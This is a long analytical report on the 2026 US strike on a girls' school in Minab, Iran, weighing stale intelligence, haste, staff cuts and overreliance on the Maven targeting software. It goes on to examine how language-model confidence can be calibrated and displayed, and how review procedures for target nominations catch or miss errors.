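The 2019 note was secret and inaccessible, but there was also public evidence. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Iranian business listings also included it, according to a Reuters finding cited in Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

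Checking the targets would have taken little time by the standards of intelligence work. Ten minutes of searching for each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 21 people one eight-hour shift. Officers can't safely type a secret target list into a public search engine, but they could check it against a stored copy of maps and listings. Some targeting experts have since proposed automating that check.

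### From "human error" to over-reliance on AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. The officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human one. The Washington Post (2026) reported that the cause was probably an intelligence error affecting the target list. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded from the available analyses that a chatbot such as Claude apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing the target.

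Albergotti went further, arguing that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, said the base was a "deliberate" target, one that staff select in advance and keep on a list that may be decades old. AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. Reviewers would have looked at the base again in the day or two before the strike, but without an older image to compare with the new one, they had little reason to suspect anything. They could have asked for software to compare images pixel by pixel, but nobody has reported whether they did.

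By September, Bloomberg had published an investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry. Erfan (2026) summarizes it in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration. According to that summary, the investigators cited outdated intelligence and satellite imagery, staff cuts and an overreliance on AI. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not.

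The newsletter's headline is too strong. Its text describes AI as one of several contributing causes. The fault it reports is that people relied on software to catch a mistake already in the data. Palantir told Bloomberg there was no evidence its software was at fault and that the company was not responsible for "identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company has since added functions to Maven for finding such deficiencies.

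The accounts from March and September can both be true, because overreliance on software is a human error. In March, officials were discussing whether software had produced the wrong target, and it apparently had not. The September finding concerns whether people relied on software to notice that the target was wrong.

Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, connects the strike with a different weakness, Maven's difficulty in recognizing objects, especially in bad weather. That explanation fits this case poorly, because the school was on the target list due to a label people had attached to it years before, not because software misread a picture of it.

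### Bad data, haste, permissive rules or automation bias

Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. Accounts based on different sources agree that the entry was out of date, and a correct entry would very probably have saved the school. But bad data can't be the whole explanation, because a targeting process is supposed to include checks for wrong entries.

The same failure has happened without this software. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. At Minab, some staff apparently expected Maven to catch what the Defense Intelligence Agency had missed. In both cases people relied on a check that had not been made.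 *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two American strikes in Afghanistan, a 2015 strike on a medical facility that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians.

Haste helps explain why the last checks failed. The military struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, about three times the daily average for the first 38 days, based on the White House total of 13,000 that Klare reports. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites former officials who say the systems largely performed as programmed, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

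But the school was on an old list, and the United States had planned for years for a possible war with Iran. The analyst's note was seven years old by then. A hurried week in February doesn't explain why nobody corrected the entry in 2021, and much of the hurry was a choice. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the building had to be hit on the first morning. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder.

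Permissive rules probably mattered in a different way than in Gaza. No public account suggests that American rules allowed a strike on a school full of children. Military experts told Albergotti that a target identified as a school would have come off the target list. But the administration had weakened the offices that might have identified it. According to the summary of Bloomberg's report, Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that cuts there stopped work on updating the no-strike lists. He also said the list was already known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts removed a chance to fix an existing problem.

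Cohen reported for CNN that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to supply targets quickly at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. It isn't clear whether the school's own entry carried a warning, or whether so many entries carried warnings that commanders treated them as routine. Either way, commanders who went ahead after being told the data was stale overrode a correct warning rather than being misled by a machine.

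The UN mission reached a similar conclusion about the United States as a whole. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) quotes its finding that the country directed the strikes "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered this reckless, which is worse than negligent, and found no evidence that anyone was using the school for military purposes. According to Reuters, the mission also said the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The leaks from the American inquiry mention only a mislabeled building, not a commander. If there was such intelligence, somebody also failed to verify it, and correcting the building's label might not have stopped the strike.

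The remaining possibility is automation bias. Any staff who expected Maven to flag old data, and took the lack of a warning to mean the data was sound, made an omission error. This was automation bias only if other evidence was available and they would have been more likely to check it without Maven. Newer images and the school's website were available. It is not known whether staff would have checked them without Maven, and the example of the planners in 1999 suggests they might not have.

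Their expectation may not have been careless. If a trainer or a manual told them that Maven checked the age of intelligence, they were in the same position as the Patriot crews. If nobody told them, they assumed that software that was good at combining data was also good at checking it.

On the public evidence, automation bias seems to have been a contributing cause among the staff who prepared or reviewed the target. It is a poor explanation for why commanders approved strikes despite the warnings, since they may have knowingly taken a risk. This assessment relies on unnamed officials, and the evidence of overreliance comes from a secondhand account of what they said. The assessment could change considerably if the Pentagon published its inquiry.

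### Whether a language model's summary misled anyone

No public evidence shows that a summary written by a language model misled a reviewer in Gaza, Somalia or Minab. Maven had no language model at the time of the early strikes in Somalia. In Gaza, an officer caught both of the reported errors that involved text, the mistranslated "payment" and the exam list. Albergotti reports that Claude scanned and summarized documents for Maven at the time of the Minab strike, so a summary of the file on the base could have existed, but nobody has reported that one did or that anyone read it.

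The investigators looked at AI models early and, according to officials, thought them an unlikely cause. That is some evidence against AI as the cause, but an investigator who asks whether a model chose the target may not ask whether a model's summary left out the date of an image. The military also may not have kept the text that an officer read in 2026 if it can't tell whether machine learning contributed to a strike in 2024.

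If a model did summarize the file, even a faithful summary would have called the building part of a naval facility, because the official entry did. The summary couldn't have included the 2019 note, which was in a tool with no link to the target database. It could have done harm by omitting the age of the imagery or the warning about stale data, or by restating an old label in new words. A model with access to public records and instructions to look for evidence that the building was not a valid target might have found the school's website.

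To find out what happened, investigators would need the text each reviewer saw, a record of the source reports they opened, and the warnings on the screen when they approved the target. Investigators have already interviewed service members involved in the strike. The general leading the inquiry, who is from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April, according to lawmakers whom Cohen cites. Central Command has let only a handful of officers see what the interviews revealed.

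## Showing how confident the system is

Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence about Minab, and it did not. One remedy would be for the software to display a confidence level for every statement. If the summary of the port file had "90%" beside the sentence about missiles and "40%" beside the one about civilians, a reviewer would know which to check first. But a number that is wrong, or that the reviewer misunderstands, could do more harm than no number.

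### What 90 percent could mean

Suppose "90%" appears beside the sentence "Long crates, possibly holding missiles, entered the north shed in April." The figure could be the chance that the sentence matches the source reports. The driver reported this, so even 99 percent would be fair. The figure could also be the chance that the shed holds missiles, which depends on how reliable the driver and his cousin are and on what else is shipped in long crates, and might be 30 percent.

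An officer in a hurry might even read the 90 percent figure as the chance that the shed is a lawful target. Software can estimate the answers to factual parts of that question, such as whether apprentices still sleep in the loft. But the law also requires the commander to weigh the military advantage of the strike against the expected harm to civilians, and no later event could show that a 90 percent figure for that judgment was correct.

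Readers also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight young Americans who regularly used AI tools. Some took the percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. Several switched between meanings during a single interview. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Eight young chatbot users are a poor sample of military reviewers, but staff who expect software to catch stale data make a similar assumption that the system has already done the checking.

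Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that avoids some of this confusion. Instead of "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", a system could report that unrest followed within a certain number of weeks in 90 percent of past cases with the same indicators. The commander then knows what the software counted and can ask whether those cases resemble the present one. For the port, "inspectors found missiles at 12 of 40 sites with similar reports" would be more useful than 30 percent alone, though few headquarters are likely to have such records.

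### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often its statements prove true. The table shows hypothetical results from checking 400 statements.

| Stated confidence | Statements | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 300 | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 70% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

The lower two rows are perfectly calibrated, but the top row is overconfident. A reviewer who believes it expects 30 wrong statements among the 300 and gets 75. Researchers often summarize such a table with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of statements:

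ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − c|

For each row, n is the number of statements, a is the share that were right and c is the stated confidence. N is the total number of statements. Here the error is 300/400 × 15, or about 11 percentage points.

One of Warren's interviewees said that a confidence figure would show "how much research I should put in myself". That is a sensible use, but it depends on the top row's confidence figure being accurate. A reviewer who has time to check 100 statements and picks those marked 50 or 70 percent can find at most 38 of the 113 errors. Checking 100 at random would find about 28, so the figures help a little, but two thirds of the errors are in the top row, where the statements looked safe.

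A headquarters with such a record could print "75%" wherever the model produces "90%". That would fix the calibration but wouldn't show which 75 of the 300 statements are wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones discrimination. A system that gives every answer 60% confidence, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide what to check.

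One measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless score gets 50 percent, and most published results on factual questions are between 70 and 85 percent. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got a quarter of its answers wrong and had a discrimination of 71 percent. To reduce its error rate to 5 percent, it had to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers.

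*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that calibration scores can also mislead a buyer. Suppose two models report 100 percent confidence in every answer, and one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 75 percent. Their calibration errors are 10 and 25 points, so the first looks much better calibrated, although neither ever expresses doubt. When the researchers compared models at equal accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two.

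A model that attaches 90 percent confidence to nearly everything looks well calibrated in an exercise where it is right 90 percent of the time. If its accuracy drops to 75 percent in the first week of a war, the screen will still show 90 percent, which could mislead users.

### How to get a number out of a language model

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and computes a probability for each possible next token. In a multiple-choice test, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the model's confidence in answer B. For other short answers, engineers can ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the word "true" as its confidence.

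Token probabilities are harder to interpret in prose, because they also reflect the choice of words. A translation model may give similar probabilities to "payment" and "grip", which a reviewer needs to know, but the probabilities may look the same when the candidates are "payment" and "sum" and the choice hardly matters. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, tested whether such signals could find the words that human annotators had marked as wrong in translations from English into five languages. On a score that is 1 if a method flags every wrong word and no others, token-based methods averaged 0.12 or 0.13 across the languages, and random flagging averaged about 0.05.

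The simplest method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In the translation test, this stated confidence did no better on average, with scores from 0.10 to 0.17, and the two kinds of signal barely correlated. The test covered only two openly available models, and translation into English may be easier for them, but a reviewer of intercepts shouldn't expect either signal to find most mistranslations.

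Models' stated confidence can be quite good on short questions with clear answers. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been there, such as the color of a kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options and stating 25 percent confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 scored by a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the guessing baseline, including one of Google's newer models.

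Calibration is much worse on questions that models usually get wrong. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), 28 of the 33 results listed in August 2025 had calibration errors of 70 points or more. Contributors could submit only questions that several models had failed to answer correctly, so the test inevitably makes overconfidence look worse than it is in ordinary use. But an intelligence file can also contain questions that are harder than they look.

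*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports the test most like reading a target folder. Sánchez gave models from six companies 41 questions about invented financial documents, first with only the relevant documents and then with a full folder of distractions. The full folder lowered accuracy by 4 to 18 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 percent or more. With the full folder, those answers had an average confidence of 98 percent, but 81 percent were right. In the same range, the confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 was closer to its accuracy, averaging 94 percent with 89 percent of answers right.

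The grading exaggerated the problem somewhat. Sánchez found that the grading program had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". Originally, 72 percent of the answers graded wrong had a stated confidence of 80 or more. After provisional corrections, about half did, which is still too many for a reviewer to stop checking answers because their stated confidence is high.

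Engineers can also run the model many times and measure how often it gives the same answer. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Kaihua Ding (2026) analyzed 265,000 answers collected by 53 participants in a graduate course, who sampled 50 answers to each question in a run. On difficult science questions, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. In a smaller test of Claude models, the majority answer was wrong in 20 percent of such high-agreement cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 36 percent for Opus 4.7. Some of the answer keys may have been wrong, but the main problem is that a model can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a correct one.

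None of the three methods is clearly best. When Kaihua Ding compared them on 50 questions, agreement correlated best with being right, but the differences were well within the margin of error. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) finds that how researchers measure stated confidence and token probability can change which one looks better, even for the same answers.

Extra training improves calibration, though it remains worse on unfamiliar material. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested a method that averages stated confidence across the answers that agree. Training cut the method's calibration error from 18 to 10 points on familiar kinds of questions and from 31 to 18 on unfamiliar ones.

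### What readers do with doubt and explanations

A confidence signal can't help readers who don't see it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Participants saw the model's written explanation but not its token probabilities. With ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a discrimination of about 59 percent, compared with 75 to 78 percent for the token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained information about likely mistakes that the explanations did not convey.

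Longer explanations made people more confident without improving their judgment. This should worry designers of intelligence summaries, because a longer paragraph may persuade a commander without containing better evidence.

The researchers also had the models write versions that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people's confidence followed the wording. When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the token probabilities, calibration and discrimination both improved. But participants' own answers did not become more accurate, because most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they knew the model was probably wrong.

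In the 2026 trial, ratings of ChatGPT's likely accuracy raised physicians' scores. Physicians could set doubtful advice aside and use their own training. But a reviewer who sees "I am not sure" beside a sentence about the north shed can make an independent judgment only with access to the source reports and time to read them.

Small changes in wording also affect how much people rely on a system's answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. Intelligence reports use an impersonal style closer to the second phrase. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites studies in which reliable expressions of doubt improved people's accuracy as well as their trust.

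Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions and an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw a single score, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on words with low token probabilities. Everyone could check the answers by opening links or searching the web. Shading made people agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not change agreement but made people less sure of their own answers. Those who saw a score for each step also checked less. No display reliably improved accuracy. Each display used a different method to produce its scores, so the experiment can't show whether the layout or the scores caused these effects.

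Explanations have a similar drawback. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made 308 participants rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers if the explanation contradicted itself or the answer came with sources. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which explanations that did not reflect the model's reasoning made people accept more mistakes.

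GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists in the earlier experiment, which seems to conflict with these results, but the radiologists had the expertise to notice a bad step. A reviewer who knows the port only from the summary is more like Kim's participants, and can notice a contradiction in the text but not a plausible falsehood.

### Two reports or one

A confidence figure can also be badly wrong because someone miscounted the evidence. Suppose that before any reports arrive, an analyst puts the chance that the port compound holds missiles at 20 percent. Reports like the driver's turn up for 40 percent of compounds that hold missiles and 10 percent of those that don't, so each report is four times as likely if the compound holds missiles.

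The calculation is easiest in odds. A 20 percent chance is odds of 1 to 4. The first report multiplies the odds by four, to 1 to 1, or 50 percent. A second, independent report multiplies them by four again, to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. In general,

final odds = starting odds × kⁿ

where k is how many times likelier each report is if the claim is true, and n is the number of independent reports.

If the allied service questioned the same driver, its report adds no evidence, so n is 1 and the probability stays at 50 percent. If a third agency repeats the story and each report is wrongly counted as a separate source, the figure rises to 94 percent, even though all three reports rest on one man's word. On the American intelligence scale, 50 percent is "roughly even chance" and 94 percent is "very likely".

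A summary might read, "An allied report corroborates the delivery." The reader can't tell from that sentence whether the 80 percent case or the 50 percent case applies. If the approving commander requires 75 percent, only the 80 percent case meets the threshold, but the word "corroborates" could lead the commander to approve the strike in either case. In Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders set a threshold like this for Lavender's scores.

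None of the methods for measuring a model's confidence would reliably catch this mistake. The folder contains two reports that agree, so the sentence matches its sources. The model may well write "corroborates" on every run, with high token probabilities and a high stated confidence. These methods measure the model's confidence in its reading of the folder and can't show how many people saw the crates.

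Asking a second company's model to check the first may repeat the double counting, because both models would read the same folder and they tend to make the same mistakes. Kaihua Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 questions they both got wrong, when about five would be expected from each model's usual pattern of errors. In Sánchez's test, models from the six companies also tended to fail on the same questions, although the correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.21 after he corrected the grading. A second model can still catch a misread date, but its agreement is not independent evidence of the delivery.

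When nobody knows the allied report's source, the most accurate display is a range, such as "50 to 80 percent, depending on whether the two reports share a source". If an analyst who has read both reports thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, the best single figure is 65 percent. The range is more useful because the reviewer can see from it that a phone call to the allied service could establish which figure applies.

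### Choosing a display

The table compares how people responded to five displays. Most of the evidence comes from members of the public answering questions, so it is only a rough guide to how reviewers would respond.

| Display | What readers did | Whether they decided better |
|---|---|---|
| A number | Doubted their own answers more, but agreed with the AI about as often | Yes in one trial of physicians; no reliable gain in another experiment |
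| A scale of words | Adjusted their confidence to the wording | Sometimes, but not if they had no other way to find the answer |
| Highlighted weak claims | Agreed with the AI more in one experiment; rejected more answers, right and wrong, in another | No reliable gain |
| Links to sources | Relied less on wrong answers, but sometimes trusted weak support | Yes when they checked the sources, though some errors remained |
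| Abstention | Received no answer to rely on | Little tested |

Showing confidence as a number has the best single result, but that result may not carry over to other settings. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that percentages, labels and sources had only small effects on how accurate an answer seemed. These effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Reviewers often never learn this, so a misleading number could influence them for longer. People also respond to meaningless labels. West Point cadets followed an adviser labeled "tested" more often, although it was no more accurate.

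Word scales also cause confusion because people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Printing the percentage range next to the approved intelligence term would reduce that confusion with almost no effort, though it wouldn't improve the estimate itself.

In principle, highlighting is useful because a paragraph can mix sound and unsound statements. Sánchez describes a session in which Fable 5 gave him accurate tables of his own results along with false claims about how his study worked, all in the same confident tone. A single score for the whole reply would have hidden the difference. But shading based on token probabilities marks unusual wording as well as doubtful facts. Marking statements that rest on one secondhand source or on old reporting would be more useful, and software can get the sources and dates from the file without asking the model how sure it is.

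Of the ways to show confidence in a target file, links to sources have the strongest case because reviewers can use them to check claims they doubt. In Warren's survey of 1,000 American AI users, people who verified answers mostly searched elsewhere or inspected sources, and seldom relied on the AI's stated confidence. The Israeli experiments also suggest that details about the target affect approvals, but not that those details lead to better decisions.

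Links have to be easy to use, though. Warren and colleagues cite research in which people often ignored clickable links but paid more attention to evidence that opened within the same page. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites a study in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support. Sánchez therefore wants each statement tied to a specific passage that someone else can check. For the sentence about corroboration, the system would show both reports side by side, along with any information in the file about who told each agency.

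If a model abstains by leaving doubtful statements out of a summary, it can turn commission errors into omission errors. The note about the boatbuilder is four years old and no newer report confirms it, so a filter that removed low-confidence statements might well remove the one that could save the apprentices. If the model can't establish who uses the shed, the summary should include that fact so that the reviewer can ask for a new photograph.

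## Review procedures and whether they catch errors

A confidence display can point a reviewer to a doubtful sentence, but the reviewer still needs the time and motivation to check it. Commanders try to provide both through review procedures, such as requiring a second signature. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The value of an approval depends on what the reviewer did before giving it. A procedure that catches invented statements may miss omitted reports, and the time it takes leaves less of the shift for other work.

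### Fourteen minutes per nomination

Suppose 20 reviewers work 12-hour shifts and receive 1,000 target nominations a day. Together they have 240 hours, or 14.4 minutes per nomination. If two people must read each one, each reader has 7.2 minutes. These figures are generous because they leave no time for eating, briefing the next shift or waiting for a phone call. If each reviewer has nine productive hours, the time per nomination falls to 10.8 minutes with one reader.

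Reading the evidence takes much longer. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* describes large amounts of intelligence for each target in Iran, some of it several years old, and hundreds of locations that were reportedly added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the school strike. If a file holds 40 source reports of 300 words each, a reviewer who reads 250 words a minute needs 48 minutes to read it, without stopping to look at a photograph or think about a contradiction. Twenty reviewers could read 300 such files a day. The headquarters would need 67 reviewers to read all 1,000 once, or 134 to have two people read each file.

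The pace in Iran fell below 1,000 targets a day after the first day. US forces had hit 5,500 targets by March 11, The Washington Post reported, or about 460 a day. At that rate, the same 20 people would have 31 minutes per target, still too little to review the whole file. Officers had prepared many of those targets before the war, which gave them more time, but they also had to review nominations that never became strikes.

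### Judging before seeing the model's answer

One way to make people think is to have them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call any step that interrupts quick acceptance of a suggestion a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly in 75 percent of the pictures. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

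When the AI was wrong about the ingredient, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people in the forcing groups. The forcing steps raised the share of right answers on those questions from 8 to 27 percent. But people who had no AI got 49 percent right, so the steps recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. Over all questions, including those the AI got right, the steps made no detectable difference to accuracy. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short delay.

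Later tests have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to reviewing a summary. The researchers gave 214 people plans and drafts that a language model had written for five office tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to say what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. None of these groups accepted faulty drafts significantly less often than a control group. The abstract says the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the only significant difference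 was between the group that answered them and the group that answered what-if questions. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, people who answered questions about assumptions were less likely than the control group to judge the drafts correctly. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so reviewers' opinions of a procedure's usefulness are a poor basis for choosing one.

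Experts who answer first seem less likely to accept an AI's answers, whether right or wrong. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eight recorded their own answers before seeing the AI's, and 11 saw the AI's from the start. Those who answered first agreed with 65 percent of the findings the AI flagged, compared with 71 percent for the others. Answering first took no longer, about 190 seconds per image on average. But these radiologists changed their answers in only 5 percent of the cases where the AI disagreed with them, although the AI was more accurate than they were.

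On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who answered first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. The group was too small for these differences to be reliable. If they carried over to 1,000 nominations, 50 of them wrong, reviewers who answered first would judge two more of the wrong ones correctly and misjudge 19 more of the right ones. A commander who thinks a wrong strike is ten times as bad as a lost target would find answering first barely worthwhile.

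When physicians used a language model, it made little difference overall whether they consulted it before or after giving their own answer. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six cases each. Physicians who consulted the model from the start scored 85 percent and those who answered first scored 82 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. Physicians without the model scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, those who started with the model did 8.9 points better. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order protects people from bad advice.

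Physicians who answered first pasted their diagnoses into the model along with the case. The model was told to analyze the case before considering those diagnoses, but in 48 percent of a sample of cases its list included all three of them. When the model had not seen any answers, its list included all three of a physician's diagnoses in only 3 percent of cases. A reviewer who writes "probably missiles" where the model can read it, then asks for the model's opinion, may get the same opinion back. The reviewer's first judgment should go into a record that the model can't read.

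Answering first added 57 seconds per case in this trial, which comes to about 16 hours for 1,000 nominations, or 7 percent of the 240 hours. But the physicians could see the whole case, and a reviewer who has only the summary has nothing else to judge from. A workable version would show the latest photograph and a few source reports selected by a fixed rule, then ask the reviewer to write down what the building is and who uses it. In the port file, a rule that selected the two newest reports would pick two from the same driver and miss the four-year-old note about the boatbuilder. A rule that always included the latest report on who occupies the building would find it.

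### Opening the source reports and translating again

At the same speed, a reviewer can read the four reports behind a summary's main claims in about five minutes, which fits into the 14.4 minutes. Reading them is the most direct way to catch invented statements, dropped caveats and wrong dates. Screen design probably affects whether reviewers do it. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone. A source passage that opens beside the claim meets that condition more easily than one stored in a folder on another network.

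Links lead only to reports that the model used, so they don't help reviewers find what it omitted. To find omissions, the reviewer has to search the folder for answers to questions that the summary leaves open. A search for "north shed" would bring up the boatbuilder's lease within a minute. Reviewers can still misread what they find, as the dermatology physicians did when they thought the cited passages supported wrong answers.

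Reviewers cannot catch a mistranslation by reading only the English. Israel requires an Arabic speaker to review translated calls used to identify targets, but this check nearly failed in the case of the word for "payment". It would be safer for the translator to listen to the recording and write down its meaning before looking at the machine's version. A two-minute call might take ten minutes this way. If 100 of the 1,000 nominations each depend on one such call, the work would take about 17 hours, and the headquarters would need linguists who know the dialect.

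The evidence for this order is indirect and comes from studies such as the one in which veterinary radiologists leaned toward an answer they had already seen. Using a second translation program as a filter saves linguists' time, since staff can send them only the passages where the two translations differ, but it will miss any error that both programs make.

### Why two readers of one summary are not independent

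Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and one reviewer, reading the summaries, catches 15 of them, or 30 percent. If a second reviewer also catches 30 percent, independently of the first, together they miss 49 percent (0.7 × 0.7) and catch 25 or 26 of the 50 errors.

Two readers are independent only if the second is no more likely to miss an error because the first missed it. Readers of the same summary don't meet this condition, because neither can catch an error that the summary doesn't show. Suppose the model left out the reports that reveal 30 of the 50 errors. Each reader catches 75 percent of the other 20, or 15 errors. If they miss those errors independently, together they catch about 19. The second reader then adds about four catches, instead of the ten or eleven that a fully independent reader would add.

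Adding a second reader also halves the time each reader has, from 14.4 minutes to 7.2. If each then catches only 50 percent of the visible errors, the pair catches 15, the same number one reader caught alone. But the nomination now has two signatures, so the commander may be more confident in it even though the review caught no more errors.

A second reader who works from the source reports and has never seen the summary can catch errors that the summary hides. If this reader catches half of all wrong nominations, the pair catches 32 or 33. This takes 48 minutes per file, so a headquarters with 20 reviewers could do it for only a fraction of the list. It would also have to keep the first reader's verdict from the second reader, because the verdict could influence them as much as a summary does.

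The veterinary study offers some evidence of shared influence. Fogliato and colleagues measured agreement among radiologists with Fleiss' kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.55 among those who saw the AI's answers from the start and 0.49 among those who answered before seeing them. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 91 and 90 percent. If the difference in agreement is real, part of the consensus came from the shared advice and added no information about the dogs.

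A dissenter assigned to argue against the nomination can supply alternative explanations, which a second signature doesn't. If asked for the best innocent explanation of long crates at a port, the dissenter may well think of boats. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* similarly recommends that anyone using AI advice think of at least one plausible alternative beforehand, then ask what evidence would tell the two apart. This recommendation is based on theories of how people generate hypotheses, so it still needs testing on reviewers.

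The dissenter's role can become a formality, because colleagues know that the dissenter would have objected to anything. One remedy is to require that each objection include a request for evidence, such as a new photograph of a building. At ten minutes each, a dissenter could review 72 target nominations in a 12-hour shift, so someone would have to choose which ones to review, perhaps those with many people living nearby or only one source.

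### Keeping reviewers alert

People who rarely find errors tend to look for them less carefully. A headquarters can counter this by planting errors, as airport security services do when they add pictures of weapons to X-ray images of bags. Adding 20 planted nominations to the 1,000 would take reviewers 4.8 hours. If only ten of the genuine nominations were wrong, the planted ones would triple the number of errors to find. After four days, the headquarters would know its reviewers' catch rate for errors like the planted ones to within about ten percentage points.

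The result depends on the kind of error the headquarters plants. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulated ward in which an AI gave some deliberately unsafe advice, such as giving a patient with high blood pressure a much higher dose of a drug that raises it. An error that obvious mainly tests whether the doctor is paying attention, so reviewers need practice with errors as subtle as a missing registry note.

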